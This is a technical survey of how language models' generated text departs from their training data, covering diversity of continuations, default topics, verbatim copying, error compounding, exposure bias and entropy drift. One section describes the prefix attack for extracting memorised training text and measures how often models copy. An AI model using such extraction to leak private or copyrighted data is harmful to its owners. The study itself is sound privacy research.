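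Wu and Farnia also tried prefixes of 8 to 32 tokens and continuations of 16 to 64. They embedded each of these texts in two-token pieces and joined the vectors, so the scores are not comparable with those for the short texts. Plain sampling scored between 1.5% and 11.4% below the training data, depending on the model and the lengths. Here the gap grew with longer continuations and shrank with longer prefixes. They attribute this to long continuations leaving more room for variety that the model can miss, and long prefixes leaving less. This does not explain why the gap shrinks when OLMo's short continuations grow from two tokens to four. Perhaps the score reaches its ceiling there, once most continuations count as unlike each other, but this is a guess.

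The score of 339 depends on the embedding model, the similarity formula and the sample size, so it shouldn't be taken as a count of anything. With a different embedding model, T5, the same kind of training text scores 50, and with a different similarity formula it scores 2.7. With 10,000 pairs instead of 20,000, OLMo's training data scores 221 and plain sampling 199. Both scores are still rising at 20,000, and Wu and Farnia prove that a finite sample underestimates the true value on average. The method also works only because some prefixes resemble each other. If every prefix were completely unlike every other, the score would be 1 however varied the continuations were. The order is the same across these embedding models, formulas and sample sizes, with training data first, then plain sampling, nucleus sampling and greedy decoding.

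Another problem with the comparison is that Wu and Farnia gave the model three-token prefixes without the text that came before them. The prefixes came from the beginnings of paragraphs with at least 500 characters and at least three sentence endings. The human writer was usually partway through a document, but nothing in the model's input indicated that a long paragraph of prose would follow. A perfect model of the training data would predict what follows those three tokens at the start of an input, which may be a headline or a line of code. Its continuations could therefore score differently from the training text even though it had learned the data perfectly, and it's hard to tell in which direction.

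Matching the training data's score doesn't guarantee matching its text. Wu and Farnia found that increasing OLMo's temperature to about 1.9 raised its score to the training data's level but reduced the share of samples within the range of real continuations to 93%. They prefer their own method, which generates ten continuations per prefix and gives more weight to underrepresented ones. It put 98% of the weight within the range of real continuations. For the prompt "A vibrant city in Northern America is", it cut Vancouver's share from 20% to 14% and raised Miami's from 2% to 5%.

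Wu and Farnia's other evidence for the method is weaker. A separate language model had a log loss of 4.94 on the high-temperature samples, 3.71 on the reweighted ones and 4.68 on real training text. The aim is to resemble the training text, and on this measure the high-temperature samples are closer to it. The reweighted samples are considerably more predictable than the training text, though Wu and Farnia treat a lower loss as better.

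Decent evidence suggests that small base models produce somewhat less varied short continuations than their training text, and the country names make it hard to dismiss this as an artefact of the embeddings. The size of the effect is uncertain. Wu and Farnia measured similar or larger gaps in image generators, most of which refine a whole picture at once, so the effect isn't limited to models that write one token at a time. It is also consistent with the finding that models assign too much probability to damaged sequences. A model that assigns too little probability to rare but sensible text can give some of the missing probability to common phrases and some to nonsense.

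### Generation from almost no prompt

Testing a model on a fixed prefix shows only how it continues that text. Seeing which subjects it writes about by default requires as little prompt as possible. Samples drawn from a perfect model without a prompt would cover subjects in about the same proportions as the training data.

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, came close to this with sixteen post-trained models from four families. They replaced the empty prompt with 36 short openings on no particular subject, such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down." They also left out the chat template, the fixed markup that normally marks text as a conversation. With the template, the models mostly asked what the user wanted to talk about. Each model wrote 16,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, and another language model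 sorted the texts by subject.

The model families differed a good deal in what they wrote. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's openly available models, wrote about programming in 27.1% of texts and mathematics in 24.6%. Literature was the most common subject for Meta's Llama models, at 9.1%. DeepSeek's models wrote about religion in 4.6% of texts, compared with less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS. Alibaba's Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions. Models within a family usually resembled each other closely, even at very different sizes. From a single text, a simple classifier could identify the family 80% of the time but the specific model only 50%.

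Kwon and Zou suggest that Qwen's exam questions reflect heavy use of exam material in training, and that mathematics and programming are prominent in every model family because the training data contains so much of both. Both explanations are plausible, but outsiders can't check them because the developers have not published the training data, so these figures shouldn't be read as a direct count of what it contains.

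There are also reasons to expect the samples to distort the mix of subjects in the training text. All sixteen models are post-trained, which shifts probabilities towards whatever the training rewarded. For a reasoning model like GPT-OSS, that probably includes a lot of mathematics and code. Top-p removes unlikely tokens at every step, so rare subjects may lose some of their share. The openings also influence the subject, even when they look neutral. Mathematics and programming ranked near the top after conversational openings and after bare punctuation, but openings like "This article presents" led more often to medicine and biology. Any single set of percentages is therefore an average over one choice of openings.

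The sorting was less of a problem. A GPT-OSS model labelled all the texts, including those written by its own family of models, so Kwon and Zou had two other models relabel about an eighth of them. Their labels matched the original ones in 75% and 72% of cases, and they still put more than half of GPT-OSS's texts under mathematics or programming.

The topics a model writes about are also a poor guide to its abilities. GPT-OSS wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of its texts, the lowest share of any model family, but according to Kwon and Zou it does not necessarily do worse than the others on tests of legal reasoning. A test question gives the model a legal context, which it almost never generates by chance.

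The model got stuck in a loop in 6.8% of the texts, with rates ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. Kwon and Zou define a loop as a phrase of at least ten characters repeated at least five times in a row and making up at least 5% of the text. Once a loop began, it almost always continued to the length limit. Such loops are rare in human documents, so they clearly depart from the training text, although post-training, top-p and the missing template may all have contributed.

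In an earlier attempt, in 2024, the researcher Beren Millidge gave models truly empty prompts and tried to infer from their outputs what they had been trained on. In some cases the inference failed. His outputs were likeliest continuations, not random samples, which limits what they can show. Greedy decoding would never show that 40% of the weather model's documents start with "rain". Similarly, a model that writes about programming in a quarter of its random samples might do so always or never once the randomness is removed. A likeliest continuation can hint that some kind of document was common in training, but it cannot show the proportions.

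### Copying

One of the loops that Kwon and Zou collected from DeepSeek contains a mathematics question labelled as coming from a human and an answer labelled as coming from "gpt", in a file format used for chatbot training data. The model may have copied this from its training data or made it up, and only someone who can search that data can tell which.

In *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (2021), McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues checked which word sequences and sentence structures in text generated by four models, including GPT-2, were absent from the training set. Because people also reuse common phrases, they did the same for human text that the models had not trained on. The generated text was clearly less novel than the human text in its small-scale structure, such as which pairs of words went together, but at least as novel in its larger-scale structure,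 such as the layout of whole sentences. The models still sometimes copied long passages, some of more than 1,000 words.

Most later work studied how much training text an attacker can extract. The usual test is the prefix attack, in which the attacker gives the model the beginning of a training document and checks whether it continues with the rest. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared this extraction with what models copy when no one is trying to make them. They tested three base models with public training data: Comma (7 billion parameters), DFM Decoder (Comma trained further on mostly Danish text), and OLMo 3 (32 billion parameters).

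For each position in an output, their program finds the longest run of tokens starting there that also occurs anywhere in the training data. For OLMo 3, this meant searching about 6 trillion tokens with a 52-terabyte index. They counted a run of at least 50 tokens as a long match, since short ones can easily arise by chance. They considered 2,000 everyday English sentences as prompts and discarded the 826 that already occurred word for word in OLMo 3's training data.

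They drew 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens in each setting. The ranges below cover four combinations of model and training data, since they checked DFM Decoder against both its English and its Danish text:

| What the model received | Outputs with a long match |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence similar to the training data but not in it | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
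| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

The models rarely copied when prompted with ordinary sentences. With no prompt, however, they copied about as much as under the prefix attack, or more, in three of the four combinations. OLMo 3 had the highest rate, at 41.4%. The exception was DFM Decoder measured against its English training data, because without a prompt this model mostly writes Danish. Of its unprompted outputs, 11% contained long matches with the Danish data. Prompting with a single common word, such as "The", also gave results close to the prefix attack in three combinations.

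A model copies more when given no prompt than when given the beginning of a training document, because the prefix attack uses randomly chosen documents and the model has memorised few of them. It produced the true next 50 tokens in only 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs, mostly for documents that occur many times. Without a prompt, a model can start with the openings that were most common in training, and these often belong to the texts repeated most in the training data. When Barmina and colleagues inspected the longest matches, about half of Comma's were licences and code, with templated web pages also common. Of 100 matches from OLMo 3, 72 were code or coding exercises. DFM Decoder's Danish matches were mostly formulaic notices from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century newspapers.

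Repetition in the training data does not fully explain long matches. When Barmina and colleagues counted only passages that occur once, Comma still produced them in 6.6% of unprompted outputs and 5.1% of outputs under the prefix attack.

Barmina and colleagues measured these rates at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95. Both settings favour likely tokens, and heavily repeated text tends to be likely, so plain sampling would probably copy less, though they didn't test it.

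The rates also don't show that the models copy more than they should, since even a perfect model would copy standard licences. We could judge whether 41% is excessive for OLMo 3 only by comparing it with the same figure for new human documents from the same sources, many of which would also contain licences and standard code. McCoy and colleagues had such a baseline for their much smaller models, but Barmina and colleagues did not calibrate their 50-token threshold against comparable text from outside the training data.

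For someone worried about private or copyrighted text, the low rates for ordinary sentences are more relevant, and they depend on the number of attempts. Between 3.3% and 7.2% of everyday sentences led to a long match in at least one of ten outputs, compared with 10.7% to 16.2% of sentences closer to the training data. These figures are for base models. Post-training changes how a model responds to a prompt, and Barmina and colleagues expect that it could make copying either more or less common.

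## Must errors grow as a model continues its own text?

A model that had learned its source exactly could write documents of any length without drifting from it. Real models get the probabilities slightly wrong at almost every token, and each token the sampler draws becomes input for the next. Some researchers conclude that small errors must grow until long texts become incoherent. Others have proved that, under certain conditions, the errors need not depend on length. The mathematics on both sides is mostly sound, and the dispute is about which assumptions fit language models.

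### Adding up errors token by token

The chain rule turns a document's probability into a product, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The KL divergence between a source $P$ and a model $Q$ therefore splits into one term per position:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{t}\;\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P}$ is the average over prefixes drawn from the source, and a document that has already ended contributes zero. Huszár (2015) writes out the two-token case in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*.

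The weather diary gives an example of this sum. Its entries open with "sun" and "rain" equally often, while the toy model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, an error of 0.03 bits. After "sun" the model matches the diary exactly. After "rain" the diary adds "again" half the time and the model only a tenth of the time, an error of 0.74 bits. Half the entries open with "rain", so this adds 0.37 bits. The total is 0.40 bits, the same as when comparing whole documents.

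Every prefix in the formula comes from the source. The excess loss on human text under teacher forcing, summed over tokens, therefore equals the full divergence between human documents and freely generated ones, even though the model generates nothing during the measurement. If the average excess per token stays constant, the total grows only in proportion to length.

Even so, the total soon becomes too large for Pinsker's inequality to be useful. The inequality limits the statistical distance to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, with the divergence measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Since the distance can never exceed 1, this limit adds no information once the divergence reaches 2 nats. An excess of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 2 nats after 200 tokens and 10 nats after 1,000.

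A divergence of 10 nats can occur with a small or a large statistical distance. A model could be almost exactly right except on one document in a hundred, to which it gives $e^{-1000}$ times the right probability. The statistical distance would then be only 0.01. In another case, the source tosses a fair coin 1,000 times and the model tosses one that lands heads 57% of the time. Each toss adds about 0.01 nats to the divergence, and someone who counts the heads can tell the two apart about 99% of the time.

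But no single toss of the biased coin is a mistake, and text can likewise make sense even if it is easy to distinguish from human writing, perhaps because it uses a few words too often. A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* makes this objection to a proof that generated text moves ever further out of distribution. The proof doesn't establish that the text becomes incoherent or untrue.

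### LeCun's exponential argument

In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the slides of a lecture at Harvard, the AI researcher Yann LeCun called autoregressive language models "doomed" on the strength of a much shorter calculation. He pictures all possible token sequences as a branching tree, with the correct answers forming a smaller tree inside it. If each new token has a probability $e$ of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

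$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

With $e=0.01$, this probability is 37% at 100 tokens and 0.004% at 1,000. LeCun adds that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the probability halves about every 70 tokens when $e$ is 0.01, and about every 700 when $e$ is 0.001.

Miranda accepts the algebra but questions three assumptions behind it: that $e$ is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that no error can be undone. LeCun acknowledged the independence assumption beside the formula in his slides for a New York University seminar, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the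 podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether a model's training might pull its text back towards the truth.

Independence matters less than the other two. Let $e_t$ be the probability that token $t$ leaves the tree of correct answers, given that every earlier token stayed inside. The probability of a correct answer is then the product of the factors $(1-e_t)$, even if the errors depend on one another. This product falls exponentially with length if $e_t$ stays above some fixed positive level. But if $e_t$ were $0.01/t$, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct 93% of the time. As with the end token, unless some token is certain to be wrong, the chance of success goes to zero only if the $e_t$ add up to infinity.

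Each $e_t$ assumes a prefix that is still correct, so the formula describes how separate risks accumulate. It does not describe compounding in the usual sense, where one mistake makes the next more likely. The formula would apply equally to a person writing in ink who had the same chance of ruining the text with each word.

Whether an error can be undone depends on what counts as leaving the tree. Suppose a model writes "The total is 12. No, 13", and 13 is right. If the correct answers include texts that correct themselves, writing "12" didn't leave the tree, and $e$ counts only tokens after which no good continuation exists. Such tokens may be far rarer than visible slips, and their rate can't be determined from a model's log loss. If self-correcting texts don't count as correct, $e$ is easier to measure, but the formula then gives the chance of a text without a single slip, which most readers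 don't require.

Some token errors also matter more than others. In *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026) call a position a bridge if the next token has to be exact and a garden if many tokens would do. Writing a minus sign instead of a plus sign can ruin a derivation, but writing "great" instead of "excellent" rarely matters. If a text of 1,000 tokens had only ten bridges, each with a 1% risk of error, the model would get all ten right about 90% of the time.

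Miranda's alternative to LeCun's formula is a process with two states, on track and off track. If the chance of going off track is 0.01 at each token and the chance of getting back is 0.1, the probability of being on track settles at $0.1/(0.1+0.01)$, or about 91%, within a few dozen tokens and stays there however long the text gets. A 100-token answer and a 10,000-token answer would be equally likely to end on track. Miranda proposes to test which curve fits models that work with a proof-checking program, but gives no results.

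Such a checker changes the outcome even if all of LeCun's assumptions hold for the model itself. With $e=0.01$, producing a correct text of 1,000 tokens would take about 23,000 complete attempts on average, or 23 million tokens. If a perfect checker instead examines each block of ten tokens and makes the model redraw any faulty one, a block passes about 90% of the time and the whole text takes about 1,100 tokens on average, even though the model still draws one token at a time. Few kinds of writing have a perfect checker, but the calculation shows how much a model's chance of producing a correct text can depend on whether its errors are revised.

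### Exposure bias and scheduled sampling

The older worry about exposure bias is that mistakes can lead to more mistakes. Once a model has drawn an odd token, the prefix may be unlike anything in its training data. The model's next prediction may then be worse, which may make the prefix odder still.

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Wang and colleagues define the student's exposure bias as its average next-token divergence from the teacher on the student's own prefixes, minus the same average on the teacher's prefixes. This difference can be negative, as it is for the toy weather model if the diary is treated as the teacher. The model's average divergence is 0.32 bits on its own prefixes and 0.40 bits on the diary's, because it predicts badly only after "rain" and writes "rain" less often than it appears in the diary.

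In 2015 Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed a remedy called scheduled sampling. At each position in a real text, the training program keeps the real token in the prefix with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise replaces it with one drawn from the model. In either case it trains the model to predict the real next token. Training starts at $\epsilon=1$, which is ordinary teacher forcing, and gradually lowers $\epsilon$ to 0, so that the model learns to predict from prefixes that contain its own output. The method contributed to the winning entry in the 2015 MSCOCO image-captioning contest.

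Huszár proved that this procedure optimises the wrong objective. Suppose the source is the weather model from the worked example, where "again" follows "sun" 50% of the time and "rain" 10% of the time, or 34% overall. At $\epsilon=0$, the program replaces every first token with a draw from the model being trained but keeps the second token of the real report. The model may be given "rain" and have to predict the "again" that really followed "sun". Because the first token now carries no information about the second, the model does best by giving "again" a probability of 34% after either word. At $\epsilon=0.5$, if the model draws first tokens with the right frequencies, the best probabilities are 42% after "sun" and 22% after "rain", instead of the true 50% and 10%.

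In the limit, a model trained this way learns which tokens are common at each position and ignores the preceding text. Huszár grants that such a model may recover well from its mistakes, since they don't affect its later predictions. He speculates that the method did so well in the contest because its users stopped training long before the model reached this bad optimum.

He himself attributes the problem to the direction of the KL divergence. Training minimises $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$, which penalises nonsense only lightly. Someone who judges samples by eye cares more about $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, which heavily penalises text people would never write but penalises missing variety only lightly. Both are zero when the model matches the source exactly, so the choice between them matters only when it doesn't. $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is impractical to minimise because the source's probabilities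 are unknown.

Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, disputes that teacher forcing is a flaw. By the chain rule, maximising the probability of real documents means predicting each token from the real text before it, and a large enough network trained this way can match its training distribution. Schmidt concludes that exposure bias is a failure to generalise, judged by some standard that is not log loss and that researchers seldom state. On this view, remedies such as scheduled sampling help when they happen to act as regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training text too closely.

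The chain rule supports Schmidt's first point. His conclusion mostly relabels the problem, since it doesn't predict how large the failure will be or whether it gets worse with length. Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that the gap between human-style prefixes and those a model generates itself still deserves separate attention. They trained student models partly on a teacher model's full next-token distributions and partly on single tokens drawn from them. These students fitted the teacher less well on the teacher's own text than students trained on full distributions alone, but they scored better on reasoning and coding tests. Their exposure bias shrank by more than their fit worsened.

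### The quadratic bound from imitation learning

Robotics researchers met the same problem earlier. In behaviour cloning, a program learns to drive by predicting what a human driver did in each recorded situation. The recordings contain few near-crashes, so a car that drifts towards the edge of the road enters situations the program has hardly seen. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) shows that teacher forcing is behaviour cloning with text, where the situation is the prefix and the action is the next token.

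Ross and Bagnell derived the classic bound in 2010. If the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in situations that the expert would produce, the chance that it has erred at least once by step $t$ is at most $t\epsilon$. In the worst case it never recovers, and it loses one point on every step after the first error. Adding up $t\epsilon$ over $T$ steps gives roughly $T^2\epsilon/2$, so the expected total loss is at most $T^2\epsilon$. If errors didn't spread, it would be $T\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.0001$, the loss without spreading is 0.01 points for 100 steps and 0.1 for 1,000 steps, while the upper bound is 1 point and 100 points.

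Ross and Bagnell also found a problem with just three situations in which the total error grows with the square of the length, so no general argument can improve the bound without further assumptions. But the bound is only an upper limit, and the total error may be far below it if errors hardly spread.

Arora and colleagues apply the same range to language models, using the KL divergence at each token as the measure of error, but neither end of the range is guaranteed to hold. The toy weather model falls below the lower end because its errors on its own prefixes add up to less than its errors on the diary's. The upper end assumes an error of at most one point per step, but the KL divergence after a bizarre prefix can be any size. The near-quadratic growth they measured in GPT-2 therefore needs to be judged on its own merits.

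DAgger, a method from 2011, trains the learner on what an expert would have done in each situation the learner reaches through its own actions. If the expert could recover from any single wrong action while adding only a small, fixed amount of error, the quadratic growth becomes linear. Applying DAgger to text would mean asking people to continue documents the model had started. Scheduled sampling looks similar but uses no expert. It replaces some words of a training text with the model's own, then still trains the model to predict the next word of the original text.

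### If the right model is among the candidates

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic bound is avoidable without DAgger. The older analysis counts wrong actions step by step. Foster and colleagues analyse log loss, which language models already use, and follow the error over whole documents. Their measure is the squared Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that never overlap:

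$$D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum_x\big(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\big)^2$$

The argument begins with the observation that minimising the sum of the token losses is the same as choosing the candidate model that gives the training documents the highest probability. Statisticians have long known how well that choice works. If there are $|\Pi|$ candidates, one of them is exactly the source, and the training set has $n$ independent documents, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the chosen model satisfies

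$$D_H^2\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The length of the documents, $H$ tokens, doesn't appear in the bound, so the bound is the same for documents of a hundred tokens or a hundred thousand. With a million candidates, 100,000 documents and $\delta=0.01$, $D_H$ is at most 0.02. The statistical distance is at most $D_H$, so any score between 0 and 1 for a whole document, such as the chance that a proof is valid, drops by at most 0.02 on average.

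Foster and colleagues prove a stronger bound for an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. The average drop in score is then at most $4R\,D_H^2$, where $R$ is the highest possible score. They also show why errors don't multiply. If the learner and the expert start from the same place, they stay in the same situation until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree somewhere is therefore the same whether the learner or the expert is in control, so it can be measured on the expert's documents.

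Human writers don't always write the same thing, so the random case applies to text. The drop in score then shrinks more slowly, and halving it can take four times as many documents. It still doesn't depend on length if the highest possible score is fixed. If a document can instead earn a point for every token, the number of documents needed to keep the average drop below a fixed number of points may grow with the square of the length. Foster and colleagues prove that consulting the expert wouldn't remove this growth in the worst case. As a share of the highest possible score, though, the drop still doesn't depend on length.

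The figure of 10 nats at 1,000 tokens depends on the excess loss per token staying the same as documents get longer, but under the theorem's conditions the error per document has a fixed limit, so the error per token has to shrink. Longer documents give the learner more tokens to learn from, and shared parameters let it apply what it learns at one position to all the others. If the excess stayed at 0.01 nats per token however much data the developers added, that would be a sign that the conditions don't hold.

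These conditions are demanding. The class of candidates must contain the true distribution, and its effective size must not grow with length. A transformer partly meets the second condition because it uses the same parameters at every position, but longer documents may still need a more complicated model. Network weights also vary continuously, so the size of the class cannot be measured by counting candidates. For a simple family of models with $d$ parameters, the bound becomes roughly $d/n$, which is informative only if documents greatly outnumber parameters.

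Foster and colleagues' own experiments gave mixed results. For a simulated walker and an Atari game, the learner's relative performance stayed about the same or improved when the task was lengthened from 50 to 500 steps. In their only text task, a small transformer learned from an expert transformer of the same design to complete strings of three kinds of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order. It did worse on longer strings, even though the right model was among the candidates. The researchers attribute this to the greater complexity of long bracket strings and point out that the expert's weights grew with length. The explanation is plausible, but weight size is only a rough proxy for complexity.

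### If no candidate is right

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, ask what happens when no candidate matches the source exactly, which statisticians call misspecification. The best candidate then has some remaining error $\min_{\pi} D_H^2$, and no amount of data can get below it. They want to know the factor $C$ by which training multiplies this error:

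$$D_H^2(\text{chosen model})\le C\cdot\min_{\pi}D_H^2(\pi)+\text{an error that vanishes with more data}$$

If $C$ is a constant, longer documents do no extra harm. For log loss, $C$ can grow in proportion to length.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose one document in a thousand is all junk. Model A is perfect on normal documents but has an excess loss of 12 nats on every token of junk. Model B predicts junk as well as it predicts normal text, but it has a slight bias at every token, like the coin that lands heads 57% of the time, and its excess loss is 0.01 nats per token. A's excess loss averages 0.012 nats per token, so B has the lower log loss. Yet A's documents differ from the source's by a statistical distance of only 0.001 at any length, while someone who counted the biased choices could tell B's documents from the source's about three times in four at 100 tokens and 99% of the time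 at 1,000. Log loss has no upper limit, so A's very high loss on a few documents outweighs its perfect performance on all the others.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove how large the factor must be for several kinds of training. The table omits constants and uses $W$ for the largest ratio between a token's true probability and the probability that any candidate gives it.

| Method | Size of the factor $C$ | Conditions |
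|---|---|---|
| Log loss | at most $H\log W/\delta$ | $W$ is finite; the result holds with probability $1-\delta$ |
| Any method that fits the positions one after another | at least $H$ in the worst case | no parameters shared between positions; holds even with unlimited data |
| $\rho$-estimator | constant | computation is impractical for large classes |
| Any fast algorithm | cannot be a constant, or grow more slowly than every power of $H$ by a certain margin | a simple class of models with two tokens; a cryptographic assumption |
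| Learning in blocks of $K$ tokens | about $H/K$ | the same simple class with bounded parameters; cost grows steeply with $K$ |

If a candidate may give zero probability to a token the source can produce, $W$ is infinite and log loss has no guarantee. When the source is a model whose probabilities are available, as in distillation, mixing a little of its distribution into each candidate during training solves this. The dependence on $\delta$ can also be avoided by training on several separate parts of the data and then using the $\rho$-estimator to choose among the few resulting models. Neither remedy removes the factor $H$.

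The $\rho$-estimator does remove it. It compares every candidate with every rival by the ratio of the probabilities they give to a whole document, and passes the ratio through a function that can't exceed 1. In the example, the junk documents could count against A only a little, so A would win. The search is difficult because the method has to find each candidate's strongest rival, and the ratios involve whole documents, so they don't separate into a sum over tokens as log loss does.

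If a standard problem in cryptography is as hard as it seems, no fast method can be much more accurate for the simple class of models that Rohatgi and colleagues study, in which fixed features of the prefix determine the next-token scores. The problem, learning parity with noise, is to discover which hidden bits determine whether a sum is odd or even when some of the answers are wrong. Their proof does not rule out a moderate improvement, such as a factor of $\sqrt H$. Learning in blocks with $K=H^{1/3}$ achieves part of this by reducing the factor to about $H^{2/3}$, but the computing time grows almost exponentially in $H^{2/3}$.

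These are worst-case results. The proof that position-by-position methods must multiply the error by at least $H$ uses a case where the best candidate's error is $2^{-H}$. At $H = 1{,}000$ tokens, a thousand times that error is still far too small to notice. Rohatgi and colleagues mention this caveat. They also question whether their measure of misspecification suits language models, whose best available error may not be small.

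### Which claims about compounding survive

Drawing one token at a time doesn't by itself make long texts fail. A sufficiently accurate model can keep the error of a whole document small at any length, and Foster and colleagues give conditions under which ordinary training finds such a model. LeCun still told an audience at Brown in April 2026 that large language models are not the future of AI, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He has other reasons for this view, including the models' limited grasp of the physical world, but the formula $(1-e)^n$ doesn't support it without evidence about $e$ and about whether models recover from errors.

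The formula does hold for a narrower class of texts. The chance of success falls exponentially if the number of places where one wrong token ruins the result grows with length, the risk of error at each one stays above some positive minimum, and errors go uncorrected. Long calculations that nobody checks come close to meeting these conditions.

The most serious remaining argument that errors must grow is that models are misspecified, since no network of practical size is likely to represent the exact distribution of human writing. If factoring is hard, no such network can even represent the distribution of documents that state a long product before its prime factors. Ordinary training may then produce a model that gets worse with length even though a better one was available. The theorems prove that this can happen, but not that it does in the models people use, and a model whose text has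 drifted statistically from human writing may still write good prose.

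## What happens to generated text as it gets longer?

One way to test whether errors accumulate in real models is to generate many long texts and track the entropy of the model's next-token distributions from start to end. Unlike the divergence from the source, entropy depends only on the model's own probabilities, so anyone with access to the model can compute it.

### Entropy calibration

A rise in entropy means little without something to compare it with. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, compared it with the model's log loss on human text. A model $Q$ is entropy calibrated for a source $P$ if the two are equal:

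$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[-\log Q(x)\big]}_{\text{entropy of the model's own texts}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[-\log Q(x)\big]}_{\text{log loss on human texts}}$$

The left side is the log loss the model would have if its own distribution were the true one, and the right side is its actual log loss.

The toy weather model isn't calibrated for the diary, because its entropy is lower than its log loss. Its texts are too uniform. A model with too much entropy tends to produce incoherent text.

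A perfect model is always calibrated, but calibration doesn't make a model good. If a model gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability in every context, its entropy would equal its log loss, yet it would write gibberish. Calibration is therefore useful for detecting drift in models that already predict well.

Braverman and colleagues' models all had too much entropy. The table gives their results as perplexities:

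| Model | Training text | Perplexity on human text | Perplexity on its own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer | Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2 | WebText | 23.7 | 61.2 |

For the two models with word-by-word plots, the entropy started near the log loss and rose as the text got longer. The two models trained on Google Billion Words had about the same log loss on human text, but one became 66% more uncertain on its own text and the other 23%, so log loss alone doesn't determine how far a model will drift.

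### How large can the gap be?

Braverman and colleagues also proved a limit on the gap. For texts of $T$ tokens, a vocabulary of $M$ tokens and an average excess log loss of $\varepsilon$ nats per token, the entropy per token differs from the log loss by at most

$$\sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\;\Big(\log M+\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{T}\Big)$$

This bound comes from applying Pinsker's inequality again, to whole texts, after mixing a tiny share of uniformly random text into the model so that no probability is extremely small. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) restates it without the vocabulary factor, so that the gap at step $t$ can reach $\varepsilon+\sqrt{\varepsilon t}$. Like the bounds from imitation learning, it is a worst case. With an excess of 0.01 nats and 1,000 tokens, the original formula allows a gap of about 48 nats, which rules nothing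 out because the entropy over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can't exceed 10.8 nats.

A model can have a good log loss and still generate text that drifts far from human text. Suppose human text has an entropy of 3 nats per token, and a model matches it exactly except for one fault. At every token, the model has a 0.1% chance of switching to uniformly random tokens for the rest of the text. Its log loss on human text, which never makes this switch, is about 3.001 nats per token. But after 1,000 tokens, 63% of the texts it generates have turned into gibberish, and its average entropy is about 7.9 nats per token.

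### Do larger models drift less?

Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement on nineteen base models from the Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from about half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. Each model continued three kinds of text, with 5,000 examples of each: Wikipedia articles, stories from an online writing forum, and solutions to programming-contest problems. For each example, the model received the first 128 tokens of a human text (plus the writing prompt or programming problem, where there was one) and wrote up to 1,024 tokens by plain sampling.

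The models' log loss on the human continuations stayed roughly constant or fell slightly at later positions, while the entropy of their own continuations rose. On Wikipedia and stories, large models had a lower log loss than small ones, but their entropy rose at a similar rate. On code, entropy rose more slowly in larger models.

In excerpts from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, text with an entropy under 1 nat per token included a numbered list of tropical storms and what appears to be a copied encyclopedia entry about a television episode. At around 2.5 nats the text read like an ordinary article, and at 5 to 7.6 nats it broke down into word salad and fragments of web code. The MAUVE score was also lower at both extremes. Text with moderate entropy can still be inaccurate. In one of the ordinary-looking excerpts, a programme debuts on 13 August and is followed by a showcase "the following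 evening on August 19".

Cao and colleagues may have overestimated the gap because they generated the text with the full models but computed its probabilities with versions compressed to 4 bits per parameter. The compressed models give this text a slightly lower average log probability than the full models do, so the measured entropy is a little too high. But it's hard to see why this would produce a gap that keeps widening over a thousand tokens.

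### Derailment by rare tokens

Cao and colleagues explain the slow improvement with a deliberately simple model of how a text goes wrong. The model only counts the $m$ tokens it trains on, then generates text by drawing tokens in proportion to their counts. Once it draws a token that appeared only once in training, it is "derailed", and its entropy is higher by a fixed amount $C$ for the rest of the text. The idea is that a network has learned too little about such a token to continue sensibly after it.

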